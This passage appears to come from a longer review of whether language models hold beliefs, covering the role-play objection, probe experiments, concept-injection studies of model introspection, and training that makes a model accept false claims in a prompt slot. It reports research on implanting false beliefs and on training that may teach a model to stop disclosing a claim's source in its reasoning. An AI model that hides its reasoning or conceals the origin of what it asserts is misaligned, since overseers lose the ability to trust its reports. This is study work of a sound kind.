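The strongest case against attributing beliefs to language models is consistent with most of these results. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. We can describe that character as honest, mistaken or deceitful, as we would a character in a novel. On this view, the model can play a flat-earther as readily as an astronomer, but unlike a human actor, it has no opinions of its own apart from the roles it plays.

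They illustrate this with a guessing game. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions, and at the end the chatbot reveals the object. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person who had really thought of an object would name the same one. The chatbot was playing a role when it claimed to have an object in mind.

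In an earlier paper, Shanahan gave a simpler reason for doubt: a basic language model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal, since representing truth might be a good way to predict words. The reply is sound, but it doesn't answer the objection from role play, because a system could represent what thousands of characters take to be true without taking anything to be true itself.

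The guessing game does suggest a test, which is to ask the model the same question again in different characters. When asked repeatedly for Australia's capital, the model names Canberra every time, whether it is speaking as a teacher, a pirate or a travel agent. A claim that stays the same across characters is less likely to be just part of one character. The implanted oven temperature was also stable. It appeared in the model's code, estimates and debates, and the model kept it even when explicitly invited to drop it.

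A defender of the objection can say that training on documents changes what *all* the characters have in common. That seems right, but it is a large concession, because content that guides every performance unless the prompt cancels it is much like Spinoza's notion of an idea that affirms itself until something else excludes it. The remaining disagreement may be about whether to call this shared background the model's beliefs.

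The experiments with probes give mixed evidence on whether a model has opinions apart from those of the character it is playing. An instruction alone reversed the ordinary probes' readings, as we would expect if they read the character's opinions. But adversarial probes could still distinguish the instructed falsehoods from the truth, and under pressure the model often went back to the truth, as we would expect if it had opinions of its own. A more decisive experiment would have one model play both a medieval monk and a modern astronomer, and look for a state that marks "The Earth goes round the Sun" as true in both roles, although only the astronomer says so. Researchers would then alter that state and check whether the model's behavior in both roles changed as a change of belief would predict.

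### Asking the model about itself

We usually find out what a person believes by asking them. A language model's answers about itself are harder to trust, because its training text contains many people's descriptions of their own minds, and it can produce similar descriptions whatever is happening inside it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) checked some of these answers against states he had created. He recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activations for a comparison text, and added the difference to its activations during a later conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. In a successful trial, the model answered that it did and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It had not yet written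 anything else from which it could have inferred the concept.

The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, have since been superseded. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. He also sets a demanding standard for introspection, under which a model's report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not rely on the model reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, and not just from a tendency to output the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the models meet this last condition.

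Others have since found similar abilities in models with public weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and find that the ability comes largely from post-training. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, and the model detected 242 of them on at least 32 per cent of trials.

A model's reports about its own states can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation. A Qwen model with about 32 billion weights almost always reported noticing nothing. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to the injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. A measure of how well its reports matched the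 nine injected concepts rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the reports carried some, but limited, information about which concept the researchers had injected.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models notice that something is odd without being able to tell what. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models even notice that the oddity is internal. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had seemed to detect injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injection in this condition too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated "thought" and neither,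 both models failed to tell the two manipulations apart. The models may have been detecting an unusual state, much as a high surprisal registers an unusual event, without representing what was wrong.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study more directly about belief, in which models had to predict how strongly their stored knowledge (for example, that the capital of France is Paris) would prevail over a false statement in the prompt (that it is Rome). Their answers fell into three categories, and on one version of the task Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48 per cent. Simple classifiers given only the initial lists of numbers that represent words such as "France" and "Rome" scored higher, at 50 and 57 per cent. The models could therefore have relied on something as simple as how common the names are, without any insight into their beliefs.

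Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a model can be wrong about itself. He forced an irrelevant word, "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the forced word, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The model seems to have based its answer on its earlier activations, and the answer was false because he had tampered with them.

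Even perfect introspection would be a limited guide to false belief. People who want to know whether they believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia usually consider whether it is the capital, and a model might do the same. It could then report its belief correctly without inspecting its internal states. But someone who holds the false belief will also report that it is true. We can learn what a system believes by asking it, but we need other evidence to determine whether the belief is true.

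### States a model can put into words

A newer method, the *Jacobian lens*, identifies the concepts that a model is poised to put into words. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that it does this by measuring how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use the lens to find a part of the model's activity that they compare to the small part of human thought that we can describe and reason with deliberately. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that these reportable states occur in a band of intermediate layers.

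This is useful because a model can be ready to express a concept that never appears in its answer. But being ready to express something is different from holding it true. For example, the model was presumably ready to express "Sydney" and "capital" while it wrote its story about the tourist. To learn about belief, researchers have to find something in these states that marks the content as true or false.

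In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make one model believe any claim placed in a special slot in its prompt, rather than play the part of a model that believed it. They looked for signs of doubt to tell the two apart. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on thousands of invented facts, each placed in the slot and followed by a document written as if it were true. Then they put new false claims in the slot, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked questions such as how high Canada's capital is above sea level.

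An answer counted as showing belief only if it followed the claim and did not mention where the claim came from. This criterion is good at separating believing from supposing. Before training, when the model went along with a claim, it almost always attributed it to the prompt, much as a person might say "on that assumption". Its belief rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model still gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

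The researchers then used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers while the model answered. False claims in the slot produced a clear signal in the original model, but in the trained model they produced about as little signal as true facts did. So the trained model does not seem to have represented the claims as false while answering as if they were true.

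But the absence of these words is weaker evidence than their presence. Someone absorbed in a novel doesn't believe it, even though they aren't constantly thinking "false". A model that was only supposing the claim might also show no sign of doubt. Researchers would learn more from the lens if they also compared the trained model with one openly writing fiction, and looked for words such as "story" or "suppose".

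Sutradhar and Roger tried to improve the model by adding a stage of training that rewarded it for following the claim without mentioning the slot, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose on several tests, but they found that the training may simply have taught the model to stop saying where the claim came from. They do not claim that the model believes what it is told about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, because they measured only its behaviour there, and it might just have been going along with what it was told.
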